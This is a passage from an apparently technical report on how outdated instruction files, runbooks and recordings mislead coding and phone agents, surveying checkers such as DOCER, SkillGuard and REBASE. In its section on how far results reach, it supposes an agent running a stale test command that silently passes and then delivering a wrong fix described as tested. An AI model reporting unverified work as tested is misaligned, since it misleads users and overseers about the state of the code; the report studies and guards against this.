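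The evidence that correcting the line saves effort is weaker than the evidence that it prevents wrong turns. The evidence for saved effort depends mainly on Sonnet and the test command, while Haiku used the fewest calls when the line was deleted. The researchers also didn't measure how long it takes to correct or delete the line. A maintainer who knows the new path should write it in, but one who doesn't can reasonably delete the line for now, since deleting it cut the number of runs in which agents used the old pyflow path from 78 to 1.

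### How far the results reach

The study covers three stale lines, two models from one company and one harness. Each line was a different kind and came from a different project with its own tasks, so the results can't show that test commands are generally riskier than code locations. The bugs were small, and agents with correct instructions fixed almost all of them. A stale line might have affected the outcome more on harder tasks.

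The researchers also selected only paths that had moved with nothing left behind to keep the old ones working, so an agent that used an old path always got some kind of failure. This excluded the most dangerous kind of stale path, one that still appears to work. If the pyflow developers had left three old tests in the original folder, the documented command would have run them and returned zero, with or without `tail`, and nothing in the output would have shown that the important tests were elsewhere. An agent could then have delivered a wrong fix and described it as tested.

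### Proposed safeguards

Mehtiyev and colleagues propose four safeguards, none of which they tested:

- The harness checks the paths in an instruction file when it loads the file, and flags those that don't exist.
- The shell runs with an option called `pipefail`, which makes a chain of commands fail if any command in it fails.
- The agent treats "no tests ran" as a failure.
- An agent that has worked around a missing path says so in its final reply and proposes the correction.

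With `pipefail`, the harness would have received pytest's error in the example above. The option doesn't recover error messages that an agent has discarded, as Haiku often did, and it can cause false alarms. For instance, `grep` returns a non-zero status when it finds no match, even if that is the desired result.

*EnvPilot* (2026), which evaluates an agent that sets up software projects, already uses a rule like the third one for grading. A run fails if the agent never runs the tests or if the test program finds none. It is less clear that an agent would apply such a rule to its own work. Kraishan added an instruction to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected, and detection of wrong values did not improve (60.6% without it, 59.6% with it). Kraishan tested this general instruction on only two versions of one model, and a specific rule about empty test runs may work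 better.

A warning may also need to include an alternative the agent can try. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that attached a note to suspicious tool results, explaining what was wrong and listing other tools the agent could use. Across four models, the share of tasks completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate comparison, a note without the list gave no measurable benefit. If the same holds for stale paths, a harness that flags a missing test folder should also give the folder's new location when the project's history shows it.

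### Evaluations that score only the final result

An evaluation that counted only fixed bugs would have shown no difference between the stale, corrected and removed lines. Reading the finished code would not have helped much either, because in four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced exactly the same patch.

That score correctly measures whether the agent can fix the bug. But the researchers ran the original tests themselves after each run, whereas in ordinary work the agent's own check may be the last one before the code is used. An evaluation that ignores the agent's check can't show whether the agent would have caught a bad fix.

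Some evaluations examine the steps. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,136 successful runs by coding agents and classed 10.7% of them as "Lucky Passes", which reached a working patch through a poor process, such as blind retries or no verification. But its method labels commands that run pytest as verification, so it would count pyflow's stale command as a check of the fix. An evaluation has to record how many tests ran and which ones, as well as whether the agent started a test program.

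The evaluation's own tests can have the same weakness. *Doc2Harness* (2026) uses the term "vacuous pass" for a test that passes even though the feature being tested may not work. In its example, a test checks that a harness stops the model from reading a file outside the project folder. A harness whose reading tool is completely broken would also pass. The benchmark therefore adds positive controls, which use the same setup to check that the conditions for a meaningful pass are in place, and it doesn't count a pass if the control fails.

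A coding agent can run its chosen test both before and after it fixes the bug. The test should fail on the broken code and pass after the fix, but with pyflow's stale command and `tail`, the shell reports success both times.

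## Checking that what a document names still exists

The pyflow test command failed because it named a folder that the developers had moved. A program that looked for the folder could have caught this before any agent ran the command. An existence check tests whether the file, command, option or control a document names is still there. The checking program extracts the names from the text, then looks for paths among the project's current files, commands among the installed programs, options in a program's help text and function names in the source code. Of all the ways to test a document, this takes the least work, because it doesn't require running the steps or understanding their purpose.

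Mehtiyev and colleagues point out that a program can also detect a stale path, unlike a stale convention, without deciding whether the document or the code is out of date. If AGENTS.md names a folder that doesn't exist, a command that needs the folder will fail whatever the team intended.

A team can run such checks on every code change, for example, so that a person can correct the document before an agent reads it. A harness can also check a single command or edit just before the agent carries it out.

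### How DOCER finds outdated references

Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, describe a checker called DOCER, which compares a project's README files and wiki pages with its source code. It works in four steps:

1. DOCER extracts candidate names from the document with regular expressions, which are patterns for text of a certain shape. One pattern matches expressions such as `ArrayList<String>`, and another matches anything between backticks, the marks that programmers put around code.
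2. It retrieves the source code as it stood when someone last updated the document, and counts how often each candidate occurs there. Only exact, whole-word matches with the same capital letters count.
3. It counts the occurrences in the current source code.
4. It flags the name as outdated if the first count is above zero and the second is zero.

Source files rarely contain their own paths, so DOCER also treats the path of an existing file, or the last part of that path, as an occurrence.

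One outdated document was a wiki page on installing glog, a Google logging library. When someone last updated the page, the name `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE` occurred once in the source code. On June 1, 2018, the developers renamed it to `DGLOG_GFLAGS_NAMESPACE`, so the count fell to zero, but the page kept the old name. The count for another name on the page, `fPIC`, fell from 21 to zero. After the researchers reported both outdated names, the maintainer deleted the page.

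The comparison with older code filters out text that looks like code but never belonged to the project, such as placeholder names. DOCER ignores this text because its count is zero in both the older and current code. A mistyped name also has a count of zero in both, so DOCER never reports it.

It also matters which older version DOCER compares with the current code. Suppose developers rename a function in March, and in April someone corrects a spelling mistake elsewhere in the README. If DOCER runs in May, it compares the current code with the code from April, which no longer contained the old name, so it flags nothing. For their analysis of whole project histories, Tan and colleagues used a broader rule that would catch this case, flagging a name if the code contained it at any earlier point while the document mentioned it.

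DOCER detected outdated references in 28.9% of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, and 82.3% had contained one at some point in their history.

A later version of the tool runs whenever a developer submits a pull request, a proposed change that other developers can review. Tan, Wagner and Treude demonstrate it in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023) on a small project whose README lists the functions `add`, `subtract`, `multiply` and `divide`. When a pull request deletes `subtract` and `divide`, the tool posts a comment listing both as potentially outdated references. The person who gets this comment has just deleted the functions, so they probably know what the README should contain instead.

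### From README files to instruction files

Treude and Baltes applied DOCER's patterns unchanged to 612 instruction files in 356 repositories. They took the older version of the code from the day developers first committed each instruction file. They left README and instruction files out of the search, so a name didn't count as present just because another document repeated it.

The patterns extracted 29,454 candidates, and the code contained 18,048 of them at the first commit. Of these, 230 (1.27%) had since disappeared from the code. Those 230 came from 82 repositories, which gives the 23.0% figure, and the median affected repository had one.

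Starting from the first commit solves the problem of the April edit but misses names added to the code later. If developers add a function in June and mention it in an existing instruction file, its count at the first commit is zero, so the check ignores it even if they delete the function in August. The true number of stale references could therefore be higher. DOCER's broad patterns, however, inflate the count by flagging names that aren't stale. One of the researchers inspected a random sample of 50 flagged names and judged 32 to be stale, 12 to be false alarms and 6 to be unclear. The false alarms were mostly common English words or generic terms that had once appeared somewhere in the code. If the sample is typical, about 150 of the 230 flags were correct. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that the method is feasible rather than as a precise estimate.

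### What a flag proves

A flag means that a piece of text used to occur in the code and no longer does. This is usually because someone renamed or deleted the thing it referred to, but not always. Tan and colleagues give two false alarms from Google projects. In clif, the developers had removed a build setting from the source code, but users with several versions of Python installed still needed it, so the documentation was right. In gnostic, `text_out` had disappeared from the code, but the program still had the feature. Change logs also cause false alarms, because they mention deleted functions on purpose. Developers can add such names to a list of names for the tool to ignore.

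A flag doesn't supply the correct name either. Treude and Baltes suggest, but haven't tested, having a language model look for the replacement in the project's history and comparing its answer with the actual rename.

When DOCER doesn't flag a name, that is weaker evidence than a flag, because DOCER can't detect a name that was wrong from the start. A simpler check of whether the name exists now can detect this error, but without the comparison with older code, it also reports every placeholder and example.

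### Paths that never existed

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) ran this simpler kind of check on 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. Their program extracted 41,090 mentions of files and folders and looked for each in the project's file tree as of early 2026. It did not find 2,182 of them, or 5.3%.

The researchers reviewed 180 of the missing paths by hand and found that 76 (42%) were real errors. The others included placeholders, folders that the software creates when it runs, and text that wasn't a path in the repository. Applying the 42% to the whole set gives an estimated error rate of 2.2%. The estimate for README files in the same set of projects was 3.5%, which the researchers regard as similar.

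According to the project histories, about 56% of the real errors were present from the day someone wrote them, and the other 44% became stale later. Some of the original errors were in capitalization, such as `skill.md` for `SKILL.md`. Others described a planned layout that the team never built, and a few paths appeared to be invented. DOCER's comparison with older code would have discarded these original errors as noise. For 27 of the 76 real errors, a file of the same name existed elsewhere in the repository, so a checker could often suggest a likely replacement.

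Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 paths that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months. In that time 1,151 (2.6%) became stale, typically about 20 days after someone wrote them. Developers corrected or removed 61% of the stale paths, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The remaining 445 were still in the files at the end of the study, a median of 59 days after going stale. If developers don't correct a path when they move the code, they tend not to correct it for months, which is a good reason to run the check then.

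Given these results, an agent that looks up every path in an instruction file will find nearly all of them. When it doesn't find one, the document may still be correct, so the agent has reason to search further before concluding that the line is stale.

### Rules that the code already breaks

Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries, such as "Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it." MUI is a library of interface components, which a source file must import before using. A language model translated each rule into a form a program could test, and the first author reviewed the translations. The program then searched the code for forbidden imports.

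It reported that the code already broke 51 of the rules on the day someone wrote them. Human reviewers confirmed 33 of these, or 18% of all the rules. In most of the other 18, the test didn't match the rule's meaning, for example because it missed an exception. In 26 of the 33 confirmed, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file.

A documented path is wrong if its folder is missing, but a rule that forbids an import can still be right when the code contains that import. The project that was removing MUI had 132 forbidden imports when someone wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study, so the team was evidently carrying it out. Another project forbade its business code from importing a standard data-handling library and had 107 forbidden imports on both dates. That team may have abandoned the rule or applied it only to new code. The researchers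 recommend that developers mark such rules as goals.

### Warnings based on recent commits

A check can also monitor the code a document describes instead of the names in the document. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes such a check in a multiplayer game of about 108,000 lines of code, which one developer built with Claude Code. The agents worked from 34 specification documents, each covering one part of the game, such as saving or combat. Vasilopoulos identifies outdated specifications as the main failure mode of this setup.

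In one case, a project had moved to a system that computed characters' statistics, but its combat specification still referred to the old fields for them. The agent followed the specification and routed the damage calculations through the deprecated code. The result looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. Deprecated code is code that developers want to stop using but haven't necessarily deleted, so the old fields were presumably still there, and checking that they existed would not have revealed the problem.

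The project's warning program has a list of which source files belong to which part of the game. When a session starts, it reads the recent commits and adds a warning to the agent's context if someone has changed the source files for one part without updating the specification. A change to the combat code alone would produce a warning even if every name in the specification still existed.

The warning is much less specific than a missing name, though. It doesn't identify the outdated sentence, and a harmless correction to a combat file would also trigger it. If the developer edited the specification but missed the outdated sentence, there would be no warning. Vasilopoulos doesn't report how many warnings were right, and the experience comes from one developer and one project. Keeping the documents current took about one to two hours a week.

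### Testing only what a skill depends on

Any check that tests every name it can extract is prone to false alarms. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, argue that a checker should first determine whether the document depends on the name. For example, a newer release usually doesn't matter if the old version number appears in a comment, but it may matter a great deal if the number appears in a line that sets which version of a library to install.

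Their program, SkillGuard, reads a skill file in two passes. The first uses fixed patterns to extract items such as web addresses, version numbers, command options and environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts). In the second, a language model adds assumptions that the patterns can't capture, such as the format of a service's replies. SkillGuard records each item's type, value, source passage and role. The role is "operational" if the skill relies on the value to work and "incidental" if it doesn't. The researchers call these records contracts, and a skill typically has 15 to 40 of them.

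SkillGuard drops the incidental items, then compares the operational ones with a list of known changes, each with an old and a new value. Without such a list, it checks live sources, for example by testing whether a web address still responds or looking up what a package registry lists as available. It can miss an assumption that has no public source to check against.

The test of SkillGuard covered 880 cases. In 281 of them, something the skill depended on had changed. In the other 599, nothing relevant had changed, and SkillGuard raised no false alarms. Simpler probes that tested every address, version and setting in the text had a false-positive rate of 40%.

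This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because in 349 of the 599 cases the skill file was identical or only its formatting had changed. Only the other 250 really test the idea, because in those a value had changed that the skill didn't depend on. Zero false alarms in 250 cases is still a good result, although the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Fan and colleagues don't give the number of cases behind the 40% figure. A plain text comparison and a single pass by a language model also had no false alarms, but SkillGuard found more of the real changes, 76% compared with 30% and 45%. That result depended on the language model SkillGuard used, and with the weakest of the five it found only 24%.

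In a live test on 49 real skills, 22 of which contained something outdated, SkillGuard flagged 14. It was right about 12 of them and missed the other 10 outdated skills. The researchers later decided that the remaining two flags were also correct. One was for a documentation page that had moved and redirected to its new address, but the paper's introduction lists documentation redirects among changes that may be harmless, so the distinction between operational and incidental isn't always clear.

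A failed contract can also help a model repair the skill. When the researchers told a model only that the skill was stale, it made the right correction in 2 of 20 cases (10%). With the failed contract, it did so in 25 of 32 (78%) in one round. A plain description of the change worked in 12 of 20 (60%), which wasn't significantly different from the result with the contract. The benefit may therefore come mostly from telling the model what changed, in whatever form. The researchers counted a repair as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text, and did not run the repaired skills. SkillGuard was weakest when a change affected a whole procedure, and it repaired none of the three skills whose sign-in method had changed.

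### Checking a command before it runs

A check made just before a command runs can use the exact machine and software versions that the agent is about to use. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a tool that makes three such checks on shell commands. It has Bash parse the command without running it, to find syntax errors. It looks for the named program on the machine. It also compares each option with a list extracted from that program's help text and manual page.

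The test set contained 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples from tldr, a public collection of command summaries. The rest were invalid, split equally among four faults: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option such as `--colr`, and an invalid short option such as `-q`. Together, the three checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones.

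The figure of one half follows from the test's design, because the syntax and program checks caught every command in their own two groups and none in the two groups with invalid options. The proportion could be quite different among the mistakes that agents really make. The results for options also favor the checker, because Althoubi confirmed that the options were invalid by using the same kinds of help text that the checker reads. The checker let a command through when it found no options in the tool's help text, which explains most of the errors it missed.

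All 198 wrongly rejected commands used real options that the program had failed to extract. Althoubi gives the example `grep -rn --colour pat`, which searches the files in a folder for "pat", prints line numbers and highlights the matches. The program finds grep on the machine, confirms that Bash accepts the syntax, and then looks for `--colour` in its list of options. Grep accepts both `--colour` and `--color`, but the list may contain only `--color`. A strict check would then reject a working command, while a check that can abstain in uncertain cases would let it through.

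The version with abstention that Althoubi measured would not have helped with `--colour`, because it abstains only on a single dash followed by several letters, such as `-rn`, which could be two short options written together or one longer option. This reduced the false-positive rate from 10.0% to 7.0%. It didn't reduce the share of invalid commands caught, but none of the invalid commands in the test set used that form. Another arrangement in the same paper is better for `--colour`. The harness blocks commands with broken syntax or a missing program and only warns about unknown options, so the agent would read the warning and could run the command anyway.

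Because the option list comes from the installed version, the check can warn the agent before it runs a command from an outdated runbook with an option that a newer version has dropped. It does not check the rest of the command. It would have accepted pyflow's stale test command, because pytest was installed and only the folder was missing. Althoubi suggests checking paths as an extension.

The check takes a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command once it has read a tool's help text. Its value in practice is unknown, because the invalid commands were artificial and the whole test ran on one Linux machine. The only commands from a real agent were 42 written by a Claude model, and all were valid.

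### Pointing by position and pointing by content

If a document identifies its target by position, an existence check can pass even after the target has moved. Suppose a runbook tells the agent to replace line 14 of a settings file with `timeout: 60`, but someone has since added a comment at the top of the file. The timeout is now on line 15, and line 14 contains `retries: 3`. An existence check would pass because the file still has a line 14. An agent that follows the runbook then overwrites the retry setting and leaves the old timeout in place, and the editing tool reports success.

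Quoting the text to be replaced builds a simple precondition into an instruction. Suppose the runbook tells the agent to replace `timeout: 30` with `timeout: 60`. If someone has already changed the value to 45, the quoted text isn't in the file and the edit fails without changing anything. A comment added elsewhere in the file makes no difference, because the agent finds the line by its content.

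Althoubi measured this difference with 640 edits to 224 Python files, with the correct result of each edit known in advance. Althoubi then added or removed lines above the target or changed the indentation, as might happen between the time an agent reads a file and the time its edit arrives.

| How the edit identified its target | Applied correctly after the file changed | Applied wrongly without an error |
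|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Most similar text | 97.7% | 2.3% |

After a shift of one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits by exact quoted text never failed silently, but they often failed cleanly, because even a change in indentation prevented a match. After each clean failure, the agent has to read the file again and retry.

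Accepting the most similar text avoids most of these failures, but it causes far more silent errors when an edit has several parts, because each part has less surrounding text to match. The rate rose from 2.3% to 39%. Even exact quotations are safe only if the editing tool refuses ambiguous matches. If `timeout: 30` occurs twice in the settings file, a tool that takes the first match may change the wrong one. When Althoubi allowed this, exact quotations caused silent errors in 2.0% of trials.

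A stricter tool, Robust-Apply, requires a minimum amount of quoted text and accepts an inexact match only if it is very similar and clearly better than the second-best match. Otherwise it rejects the edit. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the tool that accepted the most similar text.

The experiment covered only code edits, but other written procedures also identify things by position. "Open the third item in Settings" and a recorded click at a fixed point on the screen both work like line numbers. "Open Security" works like quoted text, because the agent can't find the item if someone has renamed it. Writers can reduce silent failures by giving the label or existing text, even where a position would be shorter.

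### When the name survives but its meaning changes

A name can also lead an agent to the wrong target. Some edits in Althoubi's test replaced a whole function identified by its name, and 12.7% of these changed the wrong function even though nobody had altered the file. Python allows several functions in one file to share a name, for example in different classes, and the tool had picked the wrong one.

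A similar problem arises when only one thing has the name, but it no longer does what the document describes. Suppose a runbook includes the command `./release.sh --clean`, where `--clean` deletes temporary files. The developers later change the script so that `--clean` also deletes all earlier releases. The script and option still exist, so the command is still valid, and DOCER would find the same names in the code before and after the change. Tan and colleagues state that wrong descriptions of what code does are outside their tool's scope, and Althoubi limits the command check to whether a command can run as written.

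A warning based on recent commits might fire, because someone changed the script and not the runbook. It would give the agent a reason to look but wouldn't show what `--clean` now deletes. To find that out before running the command, the agent would have to read the script or try it on a copy of the files.

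## Checking a step before and after acting

The runbook command `./release.sh --clean` would pass an existence check, even though running it now deletes every earlier release. To detect such a change, an agent has to compare what a step does with what it was supposed to do. Robotics researchers developed a method for this in the early 1970s.

### Monitoring a robot's plan

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) introduced a planning program of the same name for a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program searched for a sequence of actions that would complete a given task, such as fetching a box from the next room. It worked from a description of each action: a precondition, a list of facts the action makes false (the delete list) and a list of facts it makes true (the add list). For example, the robot can go through a door from room 1 to room 2 only if it is in room 1 and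 the door connects the two rooms. The action deletes the fact that the robot is in room 1 and adds the fact that it is in room 2.

These lists describe what should happen, but a real robot can bump into things or find a door locked. A second program, PLANEX, therefore monitored the robot as it carried out the plan. At every step, PLANEX had to determine whether the plan had produced the expected results so far, which part remained, and whether that part could run in the current state of the world (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*).

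It did this with what Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, called kernel models. A kernel is the set of facts that must be true at a given point for the rest of the plan to reach the goal. PLANEX computed the kernels backwards, starting from the goal:

$$K_i = P_i \cup (K_{i+1} \setminus A_i)$$

Here $K_i$ is the kernel before action $i$, $P_i$ is the set of facts that satisfy the action's precondition, and $A_i$ is the set of facts the action adds. The kernel contains what the action needs, plus whatever later steps need that the action won't add.

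Suppose the plan for fetching the box is to go through the door and push the box back through it. The final kernel requires the box to be in the starting room. The kernel before the push requires the robot and the box to be in the next room and the door to connect the rooms. PLANEX tested the final kernel first and worked backwards until it found one that was true. If someone had already moved the box to the starting room, PLANEX stopped, because the task was complete. If the robot had failed to get through the door, only the kernel for the start of the plan was true, so PLANEX repeated the first action. If no kernel was true, it called STRIPS to make a new plan.

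Fikes described how this would work when the robot's information was wrong, using an anticipated run rather than an experiment. The robot is to push three boxes together, but its records put the first box in the wrong place, leave out an obstacle and show a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the obstacle, records it and tries again. It then finds that the first box is already next to the second, so PLANEX skips that push. When the robot reaches the closed door, STRIPS plans a route through two other doors, and PLANEX then returns to the last step of the original plan. The example includes most of what an agent needs to do with an outdated procedure, which is to retry, skip a step or find another way to the same goal.

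The kernel also lets PLANEX ignore side effects that no later step depends on, just as an administrator resetting someone's two-factor authentication can ignore a new colour scheme. Software agents have more trouble getting a kernel, because the robot's programmers wrote the preconditions and effects of every action by hand, and help pages usually leave them out. A recording of an earlier run is easier to check than a help page, because the recording program can save each screen along with the click.

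### How REBASE tests a recorded step

Agents replay recordings mainly because it takes less computation than working out every step again. In *EchoPath*, Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on repeated desktop tasks. An agent that replayed its recordings used a median of 20,370 tokens per task, while one that received earlier runs as written context and planned each step itself used 586,386. Both completed about 91% to 92% of the tasks. But a replaying agent doesn't reconsider each step, so it is especially vulnerable to changes in the software.

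Wu, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *REBASE*, tested a system that checks recordings on phones after an app update. Their test for step $k$ is a product of two conditions, each of which counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false:

$$\nu_k = [\,f_k \simeq S_k\,] \times [\,S_{k+1} \simeq S^{*}_{k+1}\,]$$

The first bracket is the element test, which is true if the recorded element, $f_k$, matches something on the current screen, $S_k$. The second is the next-screen test, which is true if the screen after the action, $S_{k+1}$, matches the screen that followed in the recording, $S^{*}_{k+1}$. The step passes only if both are true.

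To find the element, REBASE uses the accessibility tree, the structured list of a screen's elements that Android provides for screen readers and other assistive software. For each recorded element, it stores four properties, which it compares with those on the new screen:

- The role, such as button or text field, must be identical.
- The label may differ slightly. REBASE counts the single-character changes needed to turn one label into the other, scales the count by length, and accepts a result of up to 0.2.
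- The position must be close to the recorded one. Boxes that overlap by at least half count as being in the same place.
- A hash, a short code calculated from the two elements directly above this one in the tree, must be identical. This helps distinguish a "Delete" button in one menu from a "Delete" button in another.

The tolerance for labels allows small edits, such as "Sign-in" becoming "Sign in", but it can also allow a change that matters. "Delete user" and "Delete users" differ by one character in twelve, or about 0.08, so they would match if the other three properties did. The element test can't show whether the button now deletes one account or several.

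For the next-screen test, REBASE compares all the elements on the two screens and treats the screens as the same if the sets overlap by at least half. This works well for recognising the right page despite small changes in layout, but it is much less sensitive to a change within a page. If a click turns off the wrong setting in a list of 20, the step would still pass by these definitions, because the screen afterwards has nearly all the same elements and the four stored properties don't include whether a switch is on or off.

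### Steps that still run but lead elsewhere

A step can pass the element test and fail the next-screen test if the recorded button is still there but now leads somewhere else. Wu and colleagues call such a step "stale-but-walkable". For example, "Export" may have saved a file in the old version of an app but open a sharing menu in the new one. If the agent's next recorded action is to tap "Done", and the sharing menu also has a "Done" button, the agent will continue without having exported anything.

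In one experiment, the agent could still carry out the steps that an update had broken in 62.2% of executions. It then didn't notice the mismatch until three steps later, when an element was missing or the attempt ended. A check for missing controls would have caught only the other 37.8%.

Zhao and colleagues provide separate evidence that a familiar element doesn't reliably show where the agent is. Before replaying a recording, their program compares a stored image of the first target with the current screen. In an offline test, this check accepted 49 of 50 suitable screens but also 11 of 50 unsuitable ones, even though most or all of those came from a different application. They don't explain why, but many applications have similar buttons.

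### Nine apps after an update

Wu and colleagues recorded paths in nine Android apps and replayed them on a later release of each. Each method attempted five tasks per app, running each task five times under each of three random seeds, for a total of 675 attempts. A program read the app's data to decide whether the task was complete. The agent controlled emulated phones and ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model compressed to run on a device. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, handled repairs in the cloud.

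| Method or version of REBASE | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Small model with no recordings | 47.7% |
| Small model with outdated recordings | 37.6% |
| Outdated recordings, with a new path recorded after a failure | 69.3% |
| Full REBASE | 93.8% |
| REBASE without checks on the device | 90.4% |
| REBASE without replay in the cloud or checks on the device | 90.5% |
| REBASE without repairs for failures on the device | 80.6% |
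| REBASE with written advice instead of executable repairs | 80.4% |
| Strong cloud model performing every step | 97.5% |

The small model did worse with an outdated recording than with none. Without a recording, it had to read each screen and choose an action, and it succeeded almost half the time. With an outdated one, it kept following the old path past the point where the app had changed. Its success rate was 10.1 percentage points lower on average, and the drop was largest, at 12.7 points, for updates that added a dialog or a permission request.

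For each app, the researchers chose the next release that had changed the accessibility tree along a recorded path. This skipped updates that couldn't have affected the recording, so the 10.1-point drop doesn't measure the effect of an average update. The apps were also all open source and from a single archive. The result still shows that a recording can go from very useful to harmful in one release. New recordings made on the later version raised the success rate by 45.6 points over using no recordings, almost exactly the gain REBASE achieved by repairing the old ones.

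### What replay, checking and repair contribute

When a new version of an app comes out, a REBASE server installs it on a virtual phone and replays the stored paths, applying both tests to each step, until one fails. The replay uses no model calls. It was possible for 86.7% of the paths, while the rest needed a login, a payment or a particular state of the user's phone. For each broken path, the cloud model works out a replacement segment and the server stores it. The user's phone then receives a short list of broken steps and downloads each replacement before it reaches the broken step.

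The phone checks a path itself if the server couldn't replay it, or if the app updates before the server's results arrive. It looks for the element before each action, then compares the resulting screen with the expected one. The agent therefore discovers that a step leads to the wrong screen after one action instead of three steps later, but this is still too late if the action can't be undone.

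When a step fails on the phone, REBASE asks the cloud for a repair and sends as little information as possible. It begins with the four properties of the missing element, which were enough to repair 27.4% of failing steps. If that fails, it sends the differences between the old and new accessibility trees around the element, which raised the figure to 79.1%. It sends a cropped image and a full screenshot last. The screenshot repaired only another 9.4% of steps, and for a typical step it was about 37 times the size of the tree differences. Repairs apparently depend mostly on knowing what changed, which a screenshot of the current page doesn't identify. The cloud tests each repair on the virtual phone before sending it, then keeps it for every other user of that version.

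The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Repairing failures on the device mattered most. Without it, the success rate fell by 13.2 points overall, and from 88.0% to 56.4% on the three apps whose new versions they had hidden from the cloud. Removing the checks on the device lowered the success rate by only 3.4 points, but the agent then carried out 3.7 outdated steps per attempt, compared with 0.1 for the full system. It usually still completed the task because the repairs let it recover. As with pyflow's stale test command, a score based on the final result does not capture most of the benefit of checking.

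These counts should be treated with some caution. When the researchers removed both cloud replay and the device checks, the agent carried out 2.4 outdated steps per attempt, fewer than when they removed only the checks, and it isn't clear why.

REBASE's 93.8% also depends on a strong model, Gemini, which wrote the repairs. Gemini completed 97.5% of attempts when it performed every step itself without recordings. REBASE's main advantage over that arrangement is that it makes only 0.20 calls to the cloud model per attempt instead of 12.57. An outdated recording might do less harm than it did here if the agent already uses a strong model and reads every screen.

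In the version of the experiment most like using a help page, the cloud model sent the phone written advice instead of a sequence of actions, and the success rate fell by 13.3 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the small model, which replays actions more reliably than it interprets advice. A larger model would probably lose less, but the result suggests that a method for checking recordings may not work as well for prose.

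### Predicting the result of a written step

A recording includes the screen that should follow each step, but the help page from the earlier example has only the instruction "click Reset two-factor authentication". The agent can still run the element test, because the instruction includes the element's label. For the next-screen test, the agent has to predict the next screen itself and compare the actual one against that prediction.

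An agent should write down what it expects to happen before it acts. If it looks at the new screen first and then asks whether the click worked, it can easily find an explanation for whatever appeared. With a definite written prediction, the agent can compare the screen to what it expected and see if it was wrong. A person who reads the log later can also see what the agent expected.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained phone agents to write down each action along with the change they expect to see. At the next step, the agent compares the screen with that expectation and records either success or no change before choosing another action. To teach the agent to recognise failures, the researchers showed it an unchanged screen with a history that listed the last action as successful. During reinforcement learning, the agent gained 1 point for a correct verdict,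 lost 0.5 for missing a success, and lost 2 for claiming a success that hadn't happened.

They then measured how often an agent chose a correct recovery after a failed action. The rate rose from 35.0% before training to 51.1% after for their 3-billion-parameter model, and from 34.1% to 52.5% for their 7-billion-parameter model. The agents produced about 45% more text per step, but the smaller model spent fewer steps repeating actions that didn't work, so it produced only 6% more text per task and took about 26% more time.

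Training on failures accounts for much of this gain. Training the smaller model only on successful steps lowered its recovery rate to 29.7%, and making 30% of the examples failures raised it to 45.5%. Rewarding the model for accurate predictions added 3 points at the end, from 48.1% to 51.1%. The researchers didn't test an agent that checked its results without first writing a prediction, so the value of the prediction itself is uncertain.

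The bigger problem for outdated documents is that a failed action in this test always left the screen unchanged, so the agent only had to distinguish the expected change from no change. It never had to recognise that a button had opened the wrong page, which is the case the 62.2% figure in REBASE covers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their agents also did better than the original models in live apps, where failures are more varied (25.1% of tasks compared with 14.9% for the larger model). But the training had also improved their choice of actions, so this isn't clear evidence of better checking.

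A prediction has to be specific to be of any use when a step leads elsewhere. *VLAA-GUI* (2026), a framework for desktop agents, has a table of results to expect from each type of action:

| Action | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Clicking a button or menu | A new element, such as a dialog, tab or highlight |
| Switching a setting | A changed label, such as "Enable" becoming "Disable" |
| Typing text | The text in the field and the cursor in a new position |
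| Exporting or saving | A new file, a success message or a changed title bar |

If nothing visible happens, the rule is to wait and look again before repeating the action. This table is a sensible starting point, and its checks for typing and saving are fairly strict. The check for clicking is weaker because it accepts any new element, including the wrong dialog. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025), which concerns software tests written in ordinary language, describes a check with the same weakness. Before a step such as "Click the link 'Sign in'", the agent checks that the required elements are on the screen. Afterwards, it checks whether the action went through and whether the interface changed. A "Sign in" link that now opens an advertisement could pass the checks before and after the click.

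The prediction should therefore include something that would be absent if the step had gone wrong, such as the name of the account or the title of the expected page. It shouldn't include details that could change harmlessly, such as the colour of a button. As with the kernel in PLANEX, the agent needs to predict only what the later steps and the goal depend on.

Even a specific prediction is less reliable than a recorded screen, because the agent may misunderstand the product. It might expect a confirmation dialog that never existed and treat a correct result as a failure. When the result doesn't match the prediction, the agent should stop and look before undoing anything. Documentation writers could prevent many of these mistakes by adding a sentence such as "The list of devices should now be empty" after the instruction.

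### A help-page step with both tests

Suppose an employee called Dana has lost her phone, and an agent has to reset her two-factor authentication. It has opened her account, then Settings, then Security. The next instruction is to click "Reset two-factor authentication". The agent writes down what it expects:

| When | What the agent expects |
|---|---|
| Before the click | The page has a button labelled "Reset two-factor authentication" |
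| After the click | A dialog asks for confirmation and names Dana, or her list of registered devices is empty |
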